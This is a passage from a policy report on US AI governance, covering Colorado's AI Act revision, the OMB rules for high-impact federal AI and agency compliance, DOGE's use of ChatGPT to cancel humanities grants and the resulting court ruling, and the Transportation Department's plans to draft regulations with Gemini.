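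Business groups asked for more time and fewer details. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the rules bind companies no earlier than twelve months after their final publication. As a fallback, Crenshaw proposed a grace period or staggered dates. The department had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding. The complaint about timing is fair, because a company can't build a process for rules that may appear days before they apply. But the April court order weakens it, because the order had already ruled out penalties for the first weeks or months.

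Crenshaw also complains that the department published no estimate of what the rules would cost businesses. The omission matters because both sides have to guess at the cost. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of a proposal's publication in the state register.

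The sharpest dispute is about when software has influenced a decision. Under the October draft, the state presumes influence if an official or manager saw the output and made a decision that matched it. A firm can rebut this, for instance by showing that the reviewer independently studied substantial information. Crenshaw objects that agreement doesn't prove influence, and that the presumption also covers a careful reviewer who reaches the same answer as the software. That is true, but only the firm has evidence of how its reviewer decided. A rejected tenant can't know whether the manager read the application or just glanced at the score. The presumption gives the firm a reason to record what its reviewer did.

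Another provision would make firms name the sources of their data, including data brokers. Crenshaw wants to let them name only categories of sources. Someone with an error in a broker's file needs the broker's name to get it fixed, and federal law already makes lenders name the credit bureau whose report they relied on. Crenshaw has a better case against presuming that a firm also knows where its suppliers' suppliers got their data. The Chamber also wants to keep the final score secret, arguing that people could use it to work out how a model functions. One tenant's score reveals very little, although a company that collected thousands might learn something.

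By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), together with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called for stronger rules. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified at the October hearing that many of the draft provisions would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility. The department had not published final rules by late November. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, wrote on 20 November that companies face two sets of requirements from 1 January, when California's narrower rules on automated decisions begin to apply alongside Colorado's.

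### Why Colorado gave way

There is little sign that the law had driven any employers away, though the fear that it would was real. TechNet and other industry groups warned in 2024 that it could discourage people from starting or expanding companies in Colorado, and the officials' letter of 2025 repeated that prediction.

The best-known company to leave was Palantir, which makes data-analysis software and moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026. Its brief announcement gave no reason, though Florida's lower taxes may have been one attraction. Moving would not have freed Palantir from the AI Act, because the act covered decisions about Colorado residents. xAI had no office in the state and still expected to have to comply. The act affected local start-ups more, because their first customers were likely to be Coloradans. A founder might reasonably have started in another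 state and avoided Colorado customers for a few years, so Colorado may have lost a small amount of business.

Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, also used this argument in March 2025 when he vetoed a bill on high-risk AI that resembled Colorado's. He said it would harm job creation and business investment. He could not cite companies that had left Virginia because of the law, since the bill was never enacted. The veto also left Colorado more isolated, which made it easier to believe that companies would leave that state.

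Connecticut doesn't fit a simple race to the bottom. After Lamont threatened a veto in 2024, the state Senate passed another bill in 2025, but the House never voted on it. Connecticut now has an AI law nonetheless. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the law began to impose duties on 1 October 2026, including a requirement that employers disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) says that the definitions in Connecticut's law on automated decisions are narrower than Colorado's. The two states began with identical bills, and both have ended up with lighter laws than they first planned, rather than no law at all.

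Colorado's leaders announced in June 2024 that they wanted to change the act, seven months before President Trump returned to office, so federal pressure can't explain why they wanted to change it. It better explains the timing, because the legislature failed to agree on a revision in 2025 and then passed one within two weeks of the court order. Federal pressure may also have affected the content, since the government's lawsuit attacked the duties about discrimination and the new law dropped all of them. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the repeal was probably a response to opposition from industry and Washington. The executive order had also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered onerous, so Colorado could lose money regardless of where companies chose to settle.

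The most consistent complaint was that the act was hard to comply with, and the legislature removed what were probably its most expensive duties, risk programmes and yearly assessments. Each violation could also cost a firm $20,000. But neither the state nor the Chamber measured the burden. Businesses also asked for another year's delay when the much lighter replacement was about to start, so their complaints are a poor guide to how heavy a duty is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the revision to criticism of the act's complexity, industry pushback, and xAI's lawsuit.

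Most likely, compliance worries and the fear of losing business made state leaders want a lighter law from the start, and the federal threat got it passed. Competition mattered mostly because officials expected the state to lose business. A national law with the same duties would have removed much of that fear, and Polis had asked for federal action when he signed the 2024 act.

### Outside auditors for six AI companies

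While the Justice Department was challenging Colorado, the White House arranged its own checks. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know exactly what will be measured.

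Neither Colorado law required an outside audit. Six large companies have committed to outside audits, but these cover how the companies control their own AI and would not show a tenant in Denver why a landlord's software rejected an application. The commitment also put no company at much of a competitive disadvantage, since the main American developers accepted it together. Colorado had no partner states after Connecticut dropped out in 2024.

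## United States agencies and the rules for their own high-impact AI

While the Justice Department was challenging Colorado's AI Act in court, federal agencies had to test risky AI systems and write impact assessments. Colorado repealed its assessment requirement in May 2026, but the federal requirement remains in force. Competition affects federal agencies only indirectly, through a president who fears falling behind other countries or a budget that leaves too few people to do the checking.

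The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets internal policy for agencies. The first version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024), appeared under President Biden and is usually called M-24-10. President Trump then ordered a rewrite to support America's "global AI dominance". The new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025. In it, the budget director, Vought (2025), told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster.

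The new OMB memo on AI is a third shorter than the old one but keeps most of its checks. Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and found the continuity more striking than the changes. Friedler contributed to the first memo while working at the White House, but the texts support the finding.

### What OMB merged, dropped and kept

M-24-10 had one set of duties for AI that affects people's safety and additional ones for AI that affects their rights. M-25-21 merges the two categories into one, high-impact AI, with a single list of duties. It also makes the independent evaluation, previously a separate duty, part of the impact assessment. The reviewer still must not have helped develop the system.

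Most of the deletions affect individuals. Under M-24-10, agencies had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as denying a benefit or treating a transaction as fraudulent. They also had to let people choose a human alternative where practicable, unless the AI was used only to detect fraud or investigate crime. M-25-21 drops both duties, along with the explicit duty to compare a system's accuracy across demographic groups. Agencies must still look for effects that may break civil rights law and take "appropriate" steps against them. Friedler and Selbst think this wording is vague enough for officials to claim success while doing little.

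OMB kept the public inventories of AI uses, the chief AI officer in each agency, and the rule that agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. But it extended the deadline from 1 December 2024, set under M-24-10, to 3 April 2026.

So much survived partly because laws Congress passed in 2020 and 2022 require OMB to issue such guidance and agencies to publish inventories. OMB kept the tests and dropped the notice, though testing a system surely takes longer than adding a sentence to a letter. If fear of losing the AI race had shaped the rewrite, OMB would probably have cut the slowest checks first. The deletions about discrimination fit better with the administration's general opposition to equity policies, and they resemble its objections to Colorado's law.

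### How a use comes to count as high-impact

An agency first has to decide whether its software is AI. Software that only follows hand-written rules doesn't count, but even a simple model that learned from past cases does. The AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to public services. M-25-21 lists 15 areas in which AI is presumed to be high-impact, including benefits, loans, fraud detection, federal hiring and immigration. The duties don't cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

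Two changes made the high-impact label easier to avoid. M-24-10 presumed that AI was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced a listed decision. M-25-21 presumes this only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can argue that the presumption never applied. The presumption is also easier to overturn. This used to require a decision by the chief AI officer personally, a risk assessment of the particular system, and a report to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can do it by writing to the chief AI officer, who shows OMB the document on request. Friedler and Selbst consider the range of covered AI largely unchanged, which is fair as a description of the lists but understates these two changes.

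The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used this flexibility in August 2026, when it advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work provides a separate justification for the decision. OPM said it wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that had assumed any use of AI in hiring needed the full set of checks.

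The argument works for an official who studies each application. But under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact even with human oversight, and an official with a long queue may simply follow the recommendation. The duties to train staff and monitor results would help reveal this, but they apply only after an agency has accepted the high-impact label. Colorado's draft rules would instead presume that the software influenced such an official.

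### Seven practices and a fraud flag

Suppose the part-time cook had opened a lunch counter in 2020 with a pandemic relief loan from the Small Business Administration (SBA), which now uses an AI model to look for fraud in its old loans. If the model is high-impact, M-25-21 requires the SBA to follow seven practices.

Before using the model, the SBA must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the model's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and an official signs it to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the model for harmful effects and train the staff who act on its flags. It must also provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the damage if the model goes wrong. The cook must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Staff and the public must be able to send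 feedback where appropriate.

The cook can hardly appeal a fraud flag without knowing about it, so when OMB dropped the notice, it also weakened the appeal it kept. The memo creates no rights for the public, so the cook couldn't sue under it either. The seven practices also don't include a log of each decision. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether the model's output becomes one depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it to make a decision.

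An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or, in the wording of both memos, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, the officer must also confirm each year that the waiver is still valid. That memo exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them.

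### What agencies had done by April 2026

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The table shows what it learned from their replies and inventories and reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the risk questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
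| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards; its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
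| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to stop any use; its inventory gave no risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, SBA | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services | Had posted no update |

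The Veterans Affairs figures suggest that the duty to stop using non-compliant AI had some effect. On a strict reading of that duty, NASA and the EPA should also have stopped using the systems that still failed a requirement.

Even a complete inventory entry proves little about how good the checks were. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes nine questions about risk management, most of them multiple choice. An agency can state that it has tested a system without publishing any results. Canada, by contrast, requires departments to publish their impact assessments.

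### How the rule can weaken while its text stands

The nine questions apply only to deployed systems that the agency considers high-impact. If the agency reclassifies a system as not high-impact, it no longer has to check the system, and the public can no longer see whether anyone has checked it.

The best-documented dispute concerns a fraud model that the SBA piloted under a $300,000 contract signed with Palantir in January 2026. The SBA's inspector general later found that the project was missing from the agency's inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that managers did not consider it high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and has the better case, because M-25-21 names both loans and fraud detection in its list of high-impact uses. The managers could answer that an investigator makes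 the final decision. Even if the pilot were high-impact, proper certification would exempt it from the seven practices, but it would still belong in the inventory. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

Other departments also classify few systems as high-impact. Health and Human Services put two of its nearly 450 uses in that category and lowered the ratings of several others, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. Veterans Affairs has 90 high-impact uses, partly because it runs hospitals, but the size of the gap suggests that the two departments also interpret the definition differently.

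The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its inventory some time after the April deadline. FedScoop found that the department had moved a few uses from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". One was a mobile identity service for travellers, and Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for the change. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a justification for each such decision. OMB's reporting instructions include a procedure for publishing waivers but not these justifications.

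When a department publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the checks or only failed to report them. In April this mattered most at DHS, whose *AI Use Case Inventory* lists Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people, as deployed and high-impact. FedScoop reported that officers had been using it since May 2025 to compare faces and fingerprints with government records. OMB also lets agencies report routine document drafting with AI under a general entry, so a regulation that a chatbot drafted might never be listed separately.

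Waivers have mattered much less. Few agencies mentioned them in April. The Energy Department had used one to skip the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it had already classified the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need the waiver. An agency that wants to avoid a check has good reason to reclassify the system instead, because a waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a yearly renewal. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, nevertheless expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach.

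### Correct labels, a shutdown and too few staff

Some reclassifications were probably correct. An office assistant that summarises emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone, and the EPA's records system may not be one either. Agencies that had labelled such tools high-impact out of caution were right to correct the labels, and doing so leaves them more time to check the systems that matter. Wrong labels also predate the current administration's push for speed. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that DHS did not verify whether its inventory described each use correctly.

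Government shutdowns could also explain the delays, at least at DHS. A partial shutdown had restricted the department's work for more than 50 days when FedScoop made its enquiry, and a 43-day shutdown had affected it the previous autumn. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected this as an excuse, since the department had known about the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries noted that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. The shutdowns make a late inventory understandable, but under M-25-21 an agency that runs out of time must still stop using a non-compliant system unless it has a waiver.

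Lack of staff is a more lasting problem. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing and resource cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal access to systems and continuous monitoring. Rojas was one official speaking mainly about IT work, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection defended human involvement at the same event. But his remarks are an example of staff cuts putting pressure on human review in an office without competitors. Health and Human Services also lists AI uses meant to make up for staff shortages, and an analyst quoted by FedScoop thought the department might have caused those shortages itself.

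### Did the checks slow anyone down?

Nobody seems to have measured whether agencies that followed the rules adopted AI more slowly. The inventories have some of the data needed, since they record each system's stage of development and the date it went into use. One test would be to compare similar systems that one agency calls high-impact and another doesn't. Comparing high-impact systems with all others would be misleading, because riskier software may take longer to introduce under any rules.

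Veterans Affairs shows that an agency can report on its checks and still use high-impact AI widely, though it might have introduced even more without them. The visible loss is the four uses it withdrew, but it is unclear whether those were useful tools held up by paperwork or faulty ones that the checks had caught.

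## Grants cancelled with ChatGPT and regulations drafted with Gemini

Members of the public can't sue an agency for ignoring M-25-21, but they can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which applies whether or not the agency uses AI. The APA governs how federal agencies make decisions and write regulations, and it lets judges set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a leading 1983 case, the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice. The Transportation Department lost that case because it had repealed a car-safety rule without considering whether to require airbags alone.

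A judge compares the agency's explanation with "the whole record", meaning everything the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. An agency therefore can't leave out unfavorable documents or substitute a better reason after someone sues. It needs records and reasons that will stand up to an outsider's review, though the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require it to test its software before using it.

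In 2025 officials used ChatGPT to help cancel more than 1,400 research and cultural grants in three weeks. By the end of the year, the Transportation Department was planning to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. No one outside the government awards these grants or writes these regulations, so the pressure for speed came from within it.

### Three weeks at the humanities endowment

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds books, archives, museums and teaching. Outside experts, staff and a council of private citizens normally assess an application before the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could recall only a couple of cancelled grants in about twenty years, and those recipients had broken the terms.

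In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had never worked in government or awarded grants before. Judge Colleen McMahon later described what they did in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

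Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh opened the grant applications.

ChatGPT classified a plan to digitise old Boston Pops concert recordings as DEI because it would share "valuable cultural heritage". It gave the same label to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. The prompt's wording, "relate at all", made such answers likely, since almost every museum or archive serves some group of people.

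Fox could have discovered this in an afternoon. He already had the staff's ratings, so he could have asked ChatGPT the question about 50 grants rated high and 50 rated not applicable. If it had answered yes for most grants in both groups, he would have known that its answers didn't distinguish the two groups.

The acting chair, Michael McDonald, received a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written any of it, and he later testified that he didn't think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare projects whose rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. McDonald knew enough about the humanities to spot the mistakes, but he lacked the information and the authority that human review requires.

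Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees couldn't stall. On 31 March Fox told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh said that nobody at the White House had pressed them and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald. But agencies did have a deadline, because an executive order of 26 February had given them 30 days to review their grants and contracts.

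DOGE sent the notices between 1 and 3 April under McDonald's name, from an email address outside the agency. One version said that the grant no longer fitted the agency's priorities and that the NEH was redirecting money to the President's agenda, but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor with a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft, says that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave. She could not have learned from such a notice how DOGE had chosen her grant.

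### From 27 documents to 3,700

The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025. The Authors Guild and several grantees followed on 12 May. In July McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations because they probably violated freedom of speech. She did not yet know that ChatGPT had been used or the details of DOGE's role, and she thought the plaintiffs had not shown that DOGE had exceeded its powers.

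The government had to hand over the record of its decision. It produced 27 documents, all created by the NEH, and none explained who had chosen the grants or how. In December the court held that the record was incomplete and ordered a further search. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed for the first time the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. With this evidence, the plaintiffs also won on the question of DOGE's powers.

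On 7 May 2026 McMahon held the mass cancellation unlawful on three grounds. It violated the First Amendment because the government had withdrawn money from projects over the views it associated with them. It violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had cancelled grants for referring to a particular race or gender (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). Finally, DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants.

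McMahon decided the case on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's powers. She did not rule on the plaintiffs' APA claims, including the claim that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, which some press accounts wrongly list among her findings. Emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether district courts can hear such claims about cancelled grants, and the plaintiffs could get the same relief on the other grounds. The APA's whole-record rule did, however, bring the evidence to light.

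The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government also could not name one case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. An agency that uses AI to make a decision is therefore as responsible for it as if an official had written it.

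Ascher overstates ChatGPT's role by describing its outputs as the basis for all of the more than 1,400 cancellations. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government cancelled as DEI, and the government's list also drew on ratings by NEH staff.

The same cuts would probably have failed in court if DOGE had made them by hand. Reading every application would not have given it the authority to cancel a grant, and cancelling grants for disfavoured views violates the First Amendment even if a person reads them carefully. Before using ChatGPT, Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and sorted the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants". So the ruling is weak evidence that courts will punish agencies merely for using AI.

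### A few weeks saved, thirteen months lost

DOGE took three weeks from its first meeting at the NEH to the cancellation notices. If ten officials had instead divided up the roughly 1,477 grants on DOGE's lists and spent two hours on each, they would have needed about seven and a half weeks, so the shortcut saved about a month. The judgment came thirteen months after the cuts. It would be unfair to weigh the month saved against those thirteen months, because a slower review by the same people with the same aim would also have ended in court.

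It also matters whether one counts the government's time or the grantees'. The government wanted to stop paying for these projects, and it did. The injunction of July 2025 stopped the NEH from giving the money to anyone else but did not order it to pay the grantees, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The judgment of May 2026 does not itself order payment either. McMahon noted that grantees who want to enforce payment may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government.

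It is unclear whether the grantees have since received their money, or whether the government has appealed. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* reports that the plaintiffs are appealing McMahon's earlier decision to exclude closed offices and programmes from the case. Even full payment would come too late for some grantees, such as Katalin Balog, a philosopher who was supposed to write her book during 2025 and had to take leave from teaching as a condition of her grant.

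In the break-even rule, DOGE's share of the loss, *s*, was close to zero. The economist Ben Zipperer similarly argues in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that a company that replaces its workers with AI and makes a worse product will lose sales, but a public agency faces no such check. Courts can provide one, but it may take years, as it did with Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments.

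The lawsuit did embarrass the government. The plaintiffs published videos of its witnesses' testimony on YouTube, and in March 2026 McMahon refused to restrict them, partly because the witnesses were public officials describing their official work.

### Should an agency keep its prompts?

The saved question and answers gave the plaintiffs direct evidence of a discriminatory motive, which Ascher points out is extremely rare in constitutional cases. An official who reads the judgment cynically might conclude that deleting the prompts is safer.

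Something similar may already have happened with other messages. According to the Clearinghouse, the plaintiffs accused McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh of using the messaging app Signal for official business without preserving the messages. McDonald testified that he had set his messages to delete automatically after a few days. The plaintiffs asked the court to draw adverse conclusions from this and order the government to pay their legal costs. They relied partly on the Federal Records Act, which gives employees 20 days to preserve official messages from private accounts.

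An agency that deletes records can also lose its case. If it can't show how it reached a decision, it has little to defend it with under the APA, and the 27 documents led to months of searches and sworn testimony that the government had tried to avoid. An honest agency has even more reason to keep a log. If the NEH had used AI to look for misspent money, and an official had checked a suspicious invoice before cancelling the grant, the saved prompt, the invoice and the official's note would be its best defence.

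So a record of prompts and answers helps an agency that acted for a lawful reason and hurts one that didn't. The people who most need watching have the strongest motive to delete the record, so they shouldn't be the ones who decide whether to keep it. An agency could have its AI accounts save every prompt and answer automatically, and let only its records office delete them. Storage is no obstacle, since 1,400 short prompts and answers take up about as much space as one photo on a phone.

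A log has limits even when nobody tampers with it. DOGE's spreadsheets let reviewers reconstruct which question led to which label, but not what ChatGPT took DEI to mean. Fox could have reduced that uncertainty by writing a definition into the prompt, which a judge could then have compared with the law.

### A draft regulation in 20 minutes

A regulation can bind an entire industry for decades, whereas a cancelled grant affects one project. An agency usually makes a regulation by publishing a proposal, inviting public comments and then issuing a final rule. In the rule's preamble, the agency gives its reasons and answers the main objections. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important drafts before publication.

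In December 2025 the Transportation Department showed more than 100 employees how Gemini could write regulations, ProPublica reported the following month, based on internal records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House, in 30 days. He said the rules didn't need to be perfect or even very good, just "good enough."

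In the demonstration, Gemini turned a few keywords into something resembling a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. The presenter dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", although judges look in the preamble for the agency's reasons.

Suppose the department wants lorries to stop within 250 feet at a certain speed. The rule's preamble has to explain why the department chose 250 feet rather than 300, using brake tests, accident data and the cost to manufacturers. Gemini can write a fluent case for either distance. If nobody at the department has compared the two distances, the preamble will give reasons for a choice that no official made.

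A defender could reply that agency heads have always signed text that somebody else wrote, and that if the brake tests support 250 feet, it shouldn't matter who typed the paragraph. That is a good answer when officials choose the figure and use Gemini only to write up their reasons, but a much weaker one when they take the figure from Gemini. Lauren McFerran of the Tech Institute at the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, told the panel covered by Government Executive that a court may be unable to tell how an advanced system reached its result, and so whether the agency reasoned at all. The Supreme Court's 2019 holding that an agency's explanation must be genuine supports her concern.

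Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* concludes that the department meant to let the model decide. The evidence is mixed. Employees expected their job to shrink to proofreading, but the department had not said who would decide what a rule required and did not answer ProPublica's questions.

Competition takes an unusual form here, since agency managers can compete for the President's attention but not for each other's regulations. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" and the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, and said that Trump was "very excited" about the plan. Two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one described such claims as posturing by agencies that want to look like leaders in AI.

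### When a faster rule is worth the risk

Slow rulemaking does harm, because a complex regulation can take years to write and a safety rule protects nobody until it takes effect. Some of the work is also tedious. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that contractors used to photocopy public comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject, which software now does quickly and rather well. The National Academy of Public Administration sees other uses for software, such as finding duplicated rules and helping people find the parts of a proposal that concern them.

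Even the aim of "good enough" can be defended. Suppose the usual procedure produces a brake rule in three years, and courts strike down one such rule in ten. A faster procedure takes one year, but courts strike down more of its rules. When a rule fails under either procedure, the department loses a year in court and then spends three years writing a replacement that survives. The usual procedure then takes an average of 3.4 years to put a lasting rule in place. The faster one takes less time on average if courts strike down fewer than 60% of its rules.

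The threat of losing in court may therefore deter a hurried agency less than lawyers assume. But Gemini speeds up only the writing, and the department must still gather evidence and give the public time to comment. If the whole process shortens from three years to two and a half, the faster procedure is worse once courts strike down more than 22.5% of its rules.

The example also assumes that a hurried rule works as well as a careful one if it survives a court challenge. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, doubted this and compared Gemini to a high school intern. An error in an aviation or pipeline rule could kill people long before a court reviews the rule.

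### What the lawyers would require

Ascher, who works on administrative law at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, thinks language models could help with rulemaking by summarising research, setting out competing views, looking for weaknesses in a draft and writing legal analysis. He thinks agencies should train staff in the models' known faults and adopt procedures to guard against made-up facts and the models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Most importantly, he thinks agencies should use a model only where an accountable official can meaningfully check its work.

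Bridget Dooling, who teaches administrative law at Ohio State University, also told ProPublica that it makes sense to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism. The consumer group Public Citizen says the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all, but offers recommendations because agencies are already doing so (Skerry, 2026).

Ascher's main condition is demanding but feasible for a single rule. If a preamble cites 300 sources and a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each, the work takes 50 hours, which fits easily into Zerzan's 30 days. Twenty such rules at once would take 1,000 hours, and Zerzan spoke of "flooding the zone". The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers. An engineer still has to judge whether the brake tests justify the distance, which is harder than checking citations.

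Sorting comments with AI needs a different safeguard. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. A mistaken instruction could do the same by accident, and nobody would notice because the excluded comments would never reach the person writing the reply. An agency could guard against both by publishing the instructions and having someone read a random sample of the excluded comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to analyse comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

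### Repealing rules with AI

A leaked DOGE presentation from July 2025 proposed eliminating half of all federal regulations, with AI drafting the documents for lawyers to edit. One tool was the SweetREX Deregulation AI Plan Builder, named after its creator, the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. Skerry writes in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that it was meant to find rules to repeal, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and write the final rule. Each agency would decide how much a person had to oversee or approve.

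Sweet pitched the tool to the Department of Housing and Urban Development, with a plan to extend it to other agencies. It was still in development in August 2025, and the department has not said whether it used the tool. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has also reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents.

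The APA requires an agency to give reasons for repealing a rule as well as for writing one, and the airbag case of 1983 was about a repeal. The agency has to consider why the rule exists and what will happen without it. A tool that searches for rules that lack a clear legal basis would not establish either.

No well-known court ruling had upheld or struck down an AI-drafted federal regulation by early December 2026. The Transportation Department had used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished in January. It is unclear whether that rule or any other AI-drafted rule has since taken effect. In August, former federal officials still described defeat in court as a risk.

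An AI-drafted rule could already be in force without the public knowing. The APA doesn't require an agency to disclose what software it used, and the agency's AI inventory need not list the rule separately. Juan-Carlos Rodriguez (2025), in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns*, found that lawyers who follow environmental agencies struggled to learn how, when and why those agencies used AI. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, warn that greater efficiency may reduce transparency.

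A company or campaign group that challenges a rule could ask for the prompts as part of the whole record. The NEH case supports this request, because the court criticised the first 27 documents for containing nothing about the use of AI. But agencies can often withhold internal drafts as part of their deliberations, and the NEH's grantees obtained such material only after months of disputes. The official whose name was on the notices in that case had never heard that ChatGPT was involved.

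## Automated welfare decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

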